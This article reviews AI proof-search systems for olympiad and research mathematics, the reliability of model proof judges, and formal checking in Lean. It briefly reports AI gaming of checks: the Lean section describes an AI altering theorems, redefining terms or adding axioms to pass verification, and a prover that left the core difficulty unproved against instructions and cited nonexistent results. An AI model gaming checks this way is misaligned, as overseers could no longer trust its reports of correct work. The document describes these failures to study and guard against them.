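### The size of the searches

DeepSeek and NVIDIA search on a much larger scale than MiniMax does.

| For each problem | MaxProof | DeepSeekMath-V2 | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs in the first batch | 32 | 64 | 384 |
| Checks per proof | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| Proofs chosen for revision per round | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| New proofs per round | 8 | 512 | 192 |
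| Maximum number of proofs | 112 | 8,256 | 1,728 |
| Ranking | Lowest score | Average score | Average score |
| The search stops after | Two proofs pass every check | One proof passes every check | One proof passes every check |
| Final choice | Knockout tournament | Highest score | Average of 48 new marks |

DeepSeek pairs each of its 64 best proofs with eight critiques and writes one revision for every pair. NVIDIA puts up to eight critiques into a single prompt. In both systems, an error that only one check detected has a fair chance of reaching the model that repairs the proof. MaxProof passes on only the critique with the lowest score.

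Ranking by the lowest score would hardly work with 64 checks. If each check wrongly rejects a correct proof 5% of the time, and the checks err independently, a correct proof passes all of them 81% of the time with four checks but only 4% of the time with 64. Almost every proof would have a bad lowest score, so ranking by it would barely separate good proofs from bad ones. The average score would still distinguish a proof with two objections from one with 40.

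NVIDIA also does more to vary its proofs than MaxProof, whose first 32 proofs differ only through random sampling. The original model and both specialists each write 16 proofs from each of eight prompts. One prompt asks for the lemmas first, another for a comparison of possible approaches, and another for a search for counterexamples. Each specialist then checks every proof eight times.

Li and colleagues report that SU-01's search on the USAMO 2026 problems used a median of 106,000 tokens for a first solution, 83,000 for a revision and 28,700 for a check. If M3's outputs were of similar length, a full MaxProof run would take about 23 million tokens per problem, or roughly $27 at M3's launch price. NVIDIA's run at the 2026 IMO averaged 385 million tokens per problem, about 17 times as many.

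### NVIDIA's audit of 300 proofs

NVIDIA's search accepts a proof only if it gets full marks in all 16 judgments. To test whether this rule was too strict, the researchers tried other rules on 300 proofs: the 25 that their system had accepted on a set of 30 development problems and 275 that it had not accepted.

GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each marked the proofs from 0 to 7, and the lowest mark was used. If the marks were more than two points apart, the models read one another's assessments and marked the proof again. A proof counted as correct only if its final mark was 7. NVIDIA published the results as percentages, which work out to 123 correct proofs and 177 flawed ones.

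| Rule for accepting a proof | Correct proofs accepted, of 123 | Flawed proofs accepted, of 177 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 8 of 8 | 95 | 56 |
| Reinforcement specialist, 8 of 8 | 44 | 22 |
| Imitation specialist, 8 of 8 | 38 | 8 |
| Both specialists, 16 of 16 | 23 | 2 |
| Both specialists, at least 14 of 16 | 50 | 30 |
| Both specialists, at least 12 of 16 | 85 | 45 |

The chosen rule rejects 100 of the 123 correct proofs. NVIDIA defends it much as MiniMax defends its own strictness, arguing that a false positive ends the search on that problem, while a wrongly rejected proof can still be revised or submitted. Relaxing the rule to 14 of 16 would gain 27 correct proofs but would also let in 28 flawed ones. MiniMax published no figures of this kind, so the audit is the best available support for MiniMax's preference for few false positives in a search.

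The audit gives less support to the way MaxProof carries out that preference. M3 does all four of MaxProof's checks, and the audit's results depended on which model did the checking. Under the same rule of eight out of eight, NVIDIA's three versions of one model accepted anywhere from 8 to 56 flawed proofs. The reinforcement specialist rejected six of the eight flawed proofs that the imitation specialist had accepted, but the original model rejected only two of them. Without a similar audit of M3, we can't tell where in that range its verifier would fall.

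The percentages don't apply to other searches, because NVIDIA deliberately filled the set with difficult, high-scoring proofs. Some of the "flawed" proofs are also nearly perfect. One of the two that passed all 16 judgments lost a single point over a formality.

The other got 0. Its argument depended on rearranging the columns of a grid, which the problem did not allow, and a counterexample refuted its answer. Three versions of the model had each judged it eight times and given it full marks every time. M3's worthless proof for Problem 6 of IMO 2025 starts with the same kind of invalid rearrangement, and so, according to Li and colleagues, does SU-01's. NVIDIA doesn't name the problem on which its system made the mistake, but ten of the 30 development problems came from recent contests, so it could also be Problem 6. Models from three organisations have therefore made this kind of mistake.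 Both SU-01 and NVIDIA's specialists learned from DeepSeek's models, which may have passed on a weakness, though that wouldn't explain M3's error unless MiniMax's unnamed judges had the same weakness. M3's verifier did better than NVIDIA's here, since it rejected nearly all of M3's proofs for Problem 6.

### Experiments that bear on MaxProof's search

NVIDIA tried and dropped several refinements that resemble parts of MaxProof. One ranked proofs by how few zeros they had received, which is close to ranking by the lowest score. The researchers had noticed that the lowest score often reflected a real gap that didn't show in the average. On 51 problems left over from the first batch, ranking by zeros and ranking by the usual average each led to accepted proofs for 44 after ten rounds. The lowest score may therefore help in deciding when to stop but make little difference in choosing what to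 revise.

Another variant gave the model lessons from other attempts at the same problem, much as MaxProof supplies summaries from its archive. It was ahead in the early rounds but finished with 42 problems solved. In another comparison, the model succeeded on 22 of 47 problems whether it combined four different proofs into one or revised one proof at a time. Differences of one or two problems in a single run could easily be chance, but none of these experiments shows a gain large enough to justify the added complexity.

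A trial of quick screening is more worrying for MaxProof. NVIDIA gave each first-round proof three checks instead of 64 and kept the best 32 for revision. For problems that the full system had solved by revision, it then traced each accepted proof back to its original draft. The quick screening had discarded that draft in 44% of cases. MaxProof checks each proof four times and selects only four for revision. Its archive keeps the others, but a promising draft may wait many rounds to be revised, or may never be revised.

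The MaxProof paper leaves open whether revising proofs is better than writing more of them, and the audit's development problems offer some evidence. When NVIDIA doubled the reinforcement specialist's first batch from 128 to 256 attempts, the jury's total for the accepted proofs rose from 87 to 92 points out of 210. In a separate search with the same specialist, 128 revisions raised the total from 47 to 82. These results favour revision, but the comparison is imperfect because the two searches used different rules for accepting a proof, and the second started lower and had more room to improve.

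Adding a second model to write proofs also helped. When NVIDIA submitted the top-ranked proof for every problem, accepted or not, 128 extra attempts by the same specialist raised the total from 135 to 139. Using about the same number of tokens for 64 attempts by the imitation specialist raised it to 159. MiniMax merged its several specialists into one model before the search. Keeping another version to write proofs as well might have improved M3's results more than a larger first batch.

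### Scores on IMO 2025 and USAMO 2026

Experts gave DeepSeekMath-V2 full marks on five of the six IMO 2025 problems, for a total of 35 points. On the 2024 Putnam, the leading contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, where the best human score was 90. It got 73.8% on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad.

SU-01 with search scored 35 on both IMO 2025 and USAMO 2026, again graded by human experts. Without search, it scored 21 on the IMO and 15 on the USAMO, according to an automatic grader. With search, the small model matched M3's score on every IMO problem and came within a point of M3's total on the USAMO. It scored 0 on USAMO Problem 2, the game for which M3 submitted a 2-point proof.

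Li and colleagues also give the USAMO thresholds, which the MaxProof paper lacks. In 2026, gold began at 25 points, the median score among the 340 competitors was 6, and the top score was 35. M3's score of 36 is well above the gold threshold and, if its two model graders were right, one point above the best human score. Its single attempts scored 26, which would also have earned gold.

IMO 2025 scores no longer distinguish these systems, since M3, SU-01 and DeepSeekMath-V2 all scored 35 points, as did the 2025 models from Google and OpenAI. Of these five, only Google's was an official entry, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

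One system's scores from two graders can differ by more than two systems' scores from the same grader. On IMOProofBench, GPT-5.5 got 90.85 in MiniMax's test and 80.7 in Li and colleagues', while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 75.71 and 72.6. The tests may have used different settings, but the larger gap for GPT-5.5 would be expected if MiniMax's grader, GPT-5.4, scored a model from its own company too generously.

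### The 2026 IMO

The 2026 contest, in Shanghai, had new problems and official marking. NVIDIA's system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold cutoff of 29. It solved four problems completely and earned one point on each of the other two, Problems 3 and 6. It used no formal prover, outside tools or internet access.

The strict acceptance rule worked well. The search accepted proofs for exactly the four problems that earned 7 points, and ran until the deadline on the other two. The average scores were less reliable, because both NVIDIA's own verifiers and, later, the jury of three outside models overscored the failed proofs for Problems 3 and 6 and so estimated the total at about 32. The audit's results also call for caution, since the same jury decided what counted as correct there.

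More computing time would not have helped much. All four full-credit proofs were ready within 76 minutes, and the six submitted proofs took 1,464 of the 4,785 GPU-hours NVIDIA used for the contest. NVIDIA let the search continue past the deadline, and after more than eight hours it produced a better proof for Problem 6. Independent mathematicians gave that proof 4 points.

Two Chinese companies announced perfect scores at the maths Olympiad, Huawei for its system Celia and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) for dots-note-3.0. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had a perfect score, according to GMA's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Xiaohongshu said it received the problems after the human contestants had finished, its model worked within a time limit without human help, and it sent the solutions to the organisers for grading. Richard Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first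 to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) reports that the model was the lightest of three in its family and still in beta. Xiaohongshu planned to release it openly. Neither article explains how the two systems were trained or how they searched for proofs, so we can't use their scores to judge MaxProof's approach.

Others ran models on the problems unofficially. Deedy Das, an investor, reported 42 points for each of four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares five models inside their makers' own coding agents and inside AutoFyn, a system for running long tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both. AutoFyn raised GLM 5.2's score from 20.7 to 32.0 points without changing the model, a larger gain than MaxProof gave M3. But none of the weaker models solved Problem 3 in any of 18 runs, just as M3's search made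 no progress on Problem 6 of the year before.

A gold-medal score at the IMO has also become cheap. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes a run in which DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, scored 30 points for 12 cents, one point above the gold cutoff. The graders did not know which model had written which proof. Cline makes coding software and ran the models in its own product, so it had an interest in a striking result. The score also comes from a single run and may not be repeatable.

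The last column of this table marks which scores can be set beside MaxProof's. "Roughly" means the same problems but different graders.

| System | Contest | Score out of 42 | Who graded it | Comparable with MaxProof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 with MaxProof | IMO 2025, USAMO 2026 | 35, 36 | Two models, lower mark kept | – |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | IMO 2025 | 35 | Experts working with DeepSeek | Roughly |
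| SU-01 with search | IMO 2025, USAMO 2026 | 35, 35 | Human experts | Roughly |
| SU-01 without search | IMO 2025, USAMO 2026 | 21, 15 | Automatic grader | No, only with M3's single attempts |
| Gemini Deep Think | IMO 2025 | 35 | Official IMO graders | Roughly |
| NVIDIA's system | IMO 2026 | 30 | Official IMO graders | No, other problems |
| dots-note-3.0 | IMO 2026 | 42 | IMO organisers, according to Xiaohongshu | No, other problems |
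| Celia | IMO 2026 | 42 | Not stated | No, other problems |
| GLM 5.2 with AutoFyn | IMO 2026 | 32.0 | A model, with a review by three IMO medallists | No, other problems and a stricter standard |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | IMO 2026 | 30 | Blind graders, for Cline | No, other problems |

It is unclear whether M3 or MaxProof took part in 2026. The press reports from July don't mention MiniMax, but they also leave out NVIDIA, which did compete.

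## How reliable are models as proof checkers, and when is formal checking better?

Researchers can test a proof checker by measuring its precision and recall on proofs that experts have already graded. Precision is the share of accepted proofs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct proofs that the checker accepts. False positives lower precision, and false negatives lower recall.

A poorly chosen set of proofs can make a checker look better than it is. NVIDIA's *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* shows this with a rule that ignores the mathematics. The rule accepts a proof only if the proof contains a row of three dashes and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". On a public set of graded proofs, this rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It works because language models often get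 geometry wrong, and because the OpenAI models that wrote many of the correct proofs put dashes between sections. A checker trained on such data could learn the same shortcut.

### Better judgement or just more strictness?

The NVIDIA researchers therefore added a test that is harder to pass by looking at style. They took 19 hard problems with whole-number answers and collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, so a judge that accepted solutions at random would have a precision of 50%.

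They then trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B, by reinforcement learning on about 3,000 proofs marked by people, rewarding it whenever its verdict matched the human one. The table shows its results before and after training, with a lenient prompt and a strict one. The test proofs are 204 attempts at contest problems from 2025, and each verdict is the majority of five.

| Judge | Precision on proofs | Recall on proofs | Precision on final answers | Recall on final answers |
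|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient prompt, untrained | 23% | 100% | 60% | 67% |
| Lenient prompt, trained | 54% | 95% | 63% | 17% |
| Strict prompt, untrained | 58% | 87% | 65% | 16% |
| Strict prompt, trained | 50% | 96% | 66% | 23% |

With the lenient prompt, training more than doubled the precision on proofs. On final answers, precision rose by only 2 points, which is within the noise, and recall fell sharply. The judge now rejected far more solutions but was hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers infer that it had learned to apply a stricter standard and spot visible faults, such as a missing justification, but had not become better at following the mathematics. They conclude from this that models often reward style.

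The table supports the part about strictness, because the strict prompt achieved about the same precision on proofs without any training. The part about style is less certain. A missing justification is a real fault in a proof, so noticing one is part of a judge's job. The judge was also smaller than the models that wrote the final-answer solutions, and may have been too weak to solve those 19 problems.

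GPT-5, a stronger judge, also made serious mistakes. The researchers had it check 48 proofs of the two hardest problems they had from USAMO 2025. All 48 had critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five readings fixed this. Because none of the proofs was correct, an error rate of 15% meant that every proof GPT-5 accepted was wrong.

### ProofVerifier

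Graded proofs are scarce because experts take a long time to read each one. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to produce them with much less human work. They had four language models write proofs of olympiad and university contest problems, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by rephrasing a reference solution or filling in steps that the researchers had removed. Three models then gave five verdicts on each proof, and the researchers kept only proofs whose five verdicts matched.

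People checked samples from 30 combinations of problem source, writing method and model. They discarded 12 combinations in which the models' verdicts were too unreliable. In the other 18, people agreed with the models 94.3% of the time. The final set had 20,904 examples and took less than 100 hours of human checking, compared with an estimated 1,200 hours for marking everything by hand. But the filter removes the proofs on which models disagree, and a new verifier might learn the most from those.

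The largest ProofVerifier model, with 32 billion parameters, judged 82.4% of 238 human-marked proofs correctly, up from 72.5% before training. GPT-5-mini judged 74.6% correctly, and accepting every proof would have been correct for 59%. On ProofBench, a set of proofs from another group, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy was only 69.4%.

These averages hide a tendency to accept flawed proofs. Yang and colleagues sorted the flawed proofs by type of error and tested their 8-billion-parameter model on each type. It caught 62% of those with unjustified assumptions, 57% of those with incomplete logic and 56% of those with invented results. These figures and its overall accuracy of 76.8% imply that it accepted about 90% of correct proofs but about 43% of flawed ones. Its accuracy was only 58% on a version of the test set in the style of a maths forum, so presentation still strongly affected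 its accuracy.

The training nearly failed in two opposite ways. Early on, the model's acceptances were short and its rejections long, because a rejection has to explain what is wrong. When every response had equal weight, training favoured the short acceptances, and the assessments shrank to almost nothing. When every token had equal weight, the assessments became long and repetitive. Yang and colleagues stabilised training by mixing the two weightings. They also used another model to withhold the reward from garbled assessments that ended in the right verdict. MaxProof's formula gives every token equal weight, which is the weighting that led to long, repetitive assessments in Yang and colleagues' training.

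### Comparing models' marks with experts' marks

Contest markers also have to decide how much a flawed proof is worth. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this, using 48 solutions to USAMO 2025 problems. They started from correct solutions and planted errors that should lose a certain number of points. Two experts then marked the resulting solutions.

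The main measure of agreement, quadratic weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of the difference in scores, so a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap. The experts reached 0.76 with each other. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without either, the best model reached 0.53. M3's verifier also appears to work without them during MaxProof's search.

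Several models graded too generously. With the same prompt and a majority vote over 16 readings, Kimi K2.5 gave 2.2 points too many on average and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4 too many, while DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 0.6 too few. Ospanov and colleagues got more accurate marks by having a model argue for each possible score from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rate how fair each argument was. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.46 to 0.63. The method needs a reference solution, so it wouldn't help in a real exam. The test is also small, and an error planted in an expert's solution may be harder to notice than one in a model's own proof.

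Models do better when they only have to decide between pass and fail. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used 1,000 olympiad solutions with human marks and counted 6 or 7 points as a pass. On a sample of 200, two inexpensive open-weight models agreed with the human decisions about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, cost 0.16 cents per solution, while Opus cost 16 cents. All the models had a reference solution.

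Grayzel also compared ways of combining three inexpensive judges. The published percentages work out to roughly these numbers:

| Who has to accept the solution | Good solutions accepted, of 341 | Flawed solutions accepted, of 659 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 277 | 63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 303 | 120 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 325 | 183 |
| At least two of the three | 311 | 107 |
| All three | 265 | 45 |

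Requiring all three judges to agree is close to the rule in MaxProof's training, where the lowest of three scores counts. It removed more than half of the false positives that a majority vote let through, but it also lost 46 good solutions. Forty-five flawed solutions still passed all three judges, about one in seven of those approved unanimously. If the judges' errors had been independent, only about three would have passed. Some of the overlap comes from nearly complete solutions, since one that people marked 5 counts as flawed. The strictest judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, let through 63 flawed solutions by itself, so adding the other two helped little.

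### When a technical error counts as a rejection

A rule that requires every judge to agree can fail for reasons unrelated to mathematics. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system of cooperating models that worked on an open problem for 186 hours, at a cost of $5,694. In the problem, two people exchange messages while an adversary erases part of what they send, and the goal is to find what share of the conversation the adversary can erase before the listener can no longer recover the message. Earlier work had placed the answer between 3/5 and 2/3.

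Whenever the system claimed a solution, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed it, and all three had to approve. They produced 36 reviews of 12 attempts, and no attempt passed. However, ten of the reviews contained no mathematical judgement. In eight, the program found no readable answer in Claude's output, and in two, the call to the model failed. The program stored all ten as "not approved", as if Claude had found an error. Ten of the 12 attempts therefore could not have passed even if their proofs were correct, and nothing in the output alerted the researchers to the problem.

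Counting failed calls as rejections does more harm as the number of judges grows. If 5% of calls fail independently and one rejection is enough to reject a proof, three judges will reject 14% of correct proofs because of failed calls alone, and 16 judges will reject 56%. Taking the lowest score has the same weakness, because one failed call recorded as a zero would give even a perfect proof a score of zero. Recording the review as missing and repeating the call fixes the problem.

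Using several different judges did help. Gemini approved three attempts that GPT rejected, each claiming that the answer was exactly 2/3. With Gemini as its only judge, the system would have announced three solutions to an open problem. No expert checked these attempts, so Gemini may have been right, though this is unlikely. A majority vote would also have rejected them, because no other judge approved anything. The result therefore supports using different models more than it supports requiring unanimity. MaxProof's search does the reverse, using four checks by the same model.

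Xu and colleagues found another fault in how the system reused its reviews. It collected lemmas for later attempts, and 24 of the 93 it added came from critiques of rejected proofs. One was a correction that a calculation gives 4/9, "not 5/8", which the system saved without the failed argument it referred to. MaxProof's summaries are less likely to lose this context because they record a proof's main problem along with its approach.

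### What Lean checks

Lean avoids many of these problems because a program, not a language model, decides whether a proof is valid. Here is the earlier result about odd numbers, with its proof by induction:

```
theorem odd_sum (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ n ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring
```

The first two lines state the theorem, and the rest proves it. The line starting with "zero" handles the case *n* = 0, where the sum is empty. The last line splits off the final odd number, replaces the remaining sum with *n*², and uses the command `ring` to do the algebra. The command either completes the step or produces an error, unlike the words "after simplification" in a prose proof. A writer can leave a gap by typing `sorry`, but Lean reports the gap and the proof doesn't count as finished.

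In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks the completed proof. A false positive can then occur only if the formal statement differs from the intended theorem or the checking software has a fault. The first risk matters more in practice. For example, if a statement accidentally required *n* to be both even and odd, Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion about *n*, because no number meets that condition.

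An AI system under pressure to succeed may also try to get around the check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a program called Comparator that guards against this by rejecting a submission that changes the theorem, redefines a term in it, or assumes the result as an axiom. Comparator also rechecks the whole proof with the kernel in a separate environment, so tampering with the first check doesn't help. People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the software that isolates them.

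*AIProver* (2026) points out that when a Lean proof starts from a prose proof, a judge must still decide whether the two follow the same strategy. So a Lean proof of a theorem doesn't show that a contestant's written argument deserves 7 points.

### The price of certainty

The main difficulty with formal checking is translating the proof into Lean. Translation also depends on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a model may find a correct argument and still fail because Mathlib lacks a standard result the argument uses. The model then has to prove that result in Lean too, which can take more work than the new argument.

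Formal proofs can be very long. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a formal version of the disproof with 14,831 lines of Lean, and another group's version has about 33,000. Both assume the same two theorems from earlier papers, whose statements the *Beyond the Library* researchers compared with the sources by hand. Lean therefore guarantees the disproof only if those theorems hold.

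AI systems now do much of this translation. The system in *LeanMarathon* (2026) formalized seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems in about 27,000 lines, with no gaps. Aristotle, a commercial system, failed on both papers after tens of hours.

### Nine Erdős problems

A system can also search for a proof in Lean from the start. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus. It starts with a theorem in Lean that has `sorry` in place of a proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file, Lean checks it, and Gemini uses the error messages to make the next edit. The full system can also send smaller steps to AlphaProof, DeepMind's specialized prover, and it keeps a database of partial proofs to build on.

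In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that their system had proved nine of 353 formal statements of open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, for a few hundred dollars each. According to *h1* (2026), a later study that repeats some of the experiments, the published costs cover only successful attempts, so they leave out the 344 failures. A simpler version of the system, without AlphaProof or the database, later solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones.

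The count of nine also depends on how one reads the statements. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine statements come from seven numbered problems, and they consider four of those problems unambiguously resolved. In two cases, the system's first proof used a different meaning of "density" from the one mathematicians later settled on. They corrected the statements, and the system proved the new versions too. Lean had checked the first proofs correctly, but people still had to decide whether those proofs were of the right theorem.

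In its failed attempts, the system often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the problem, and left that lemma unproved, even when instructed not to. It also relied on "known" results that turned out not to exist. Both kinds of gap leave a visible `sorry` in Lean, whereas in prose they might get past a model judge, much as "it can be shown" did in MiniMax's M2 cycle.

An earlier DeepMind project shows how much work people must do without this protection. It used a model to screen prose solutions to 700 Erdős problems before experts read them. According to *LeanMarathon*, experts found only 13 of 200 candidate solutions (6.5%) "meaningfully correct". *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include answers already in the literature and some of the 700 problems may not have been open. The 6.5% is still a poor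 result for the screening.

### AI mathematics in December 2026

AI has now settled famous open problems, including the unit distance conjecture in May, and many of the results have Lean versions. In July, a mathematician using Claude Fable 5 presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Adamczewski and Bloom then tested five models on 68 open Erdős problems, chosen by Bloom for their difficulty and interest, and required every solution to pass Lean. With one attempt and $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other models solved none. Further attempts raised its count to five, including a question Erdős asked in 1931, and brought the total cost to more than $220,000.

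Another was the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which concerns how many connections a network needs before it must contain every tree of a given size. Mathematicians finishing a related paper, *Are trees really just butterflies in disguise?* (2026), found that the AI's argument also proved their more general conjecture. They wrote out the adapted proof themselves, and a Lean version is available.

The pace has increased since then. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a wide range of new results from an unreleased model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs and more to follow. The average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. For claims this important, approval from a few model judges is weak evidence compared with a Lean proof of a carefully checked statement.

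### What model judges are still good for

Prose checking works for any written argument, including in fields where Mathlib has few of the necessary definitions, so it covers far more mathematics than formal checking. It is also quick and inexpensive, as Grayzel's figures show.

A model judge can also give criticism that leads to a better proof. In June 2026, the First Proof project tested AI systems on ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had kept private. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of them. A system built around the same model solved six or seven, partly because it could consult other companies' models when it got stuck. Human experts gave the final marks, so this gain doesn't depend on a model grading its own work. But reviewing 39 solutions took thirty experts, and Howlett describes the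 large amount of worthless text they had to sort through.

Those experts also judged novelty, explanation and the accuracy of citations, none of which Lean checks. Mathematicians can be certain that a proof is correct and still learn very little from it. Because of Lean, Adamczewski and Bloom are confident that GPT-6 Astra's five proofs are correct, but they write that mathematicians have yet to digest them. Bloom found the disproof of the 1931 conjecture easier to understand after restating it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. Mathematicians do this kind of work in ordinary language, and a model that can point out an unclear step is useful for it.

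AlphaProof Nexus combines formal checking with a model's judgement. Lean can only check whether a proof is complete, which doesn't help the search much in choosing between two unfinished ones. The full system therefore has a less expensive model compare partial proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and uses the rankings to decide what to work on next. If that model ranks a hopeless idea first, the search wastes some computing time, but Lean still won't accept it as a proof. MaxProof also uses M3's judgement to choose which proof to submit, so the same mistake can make it fail the problem.
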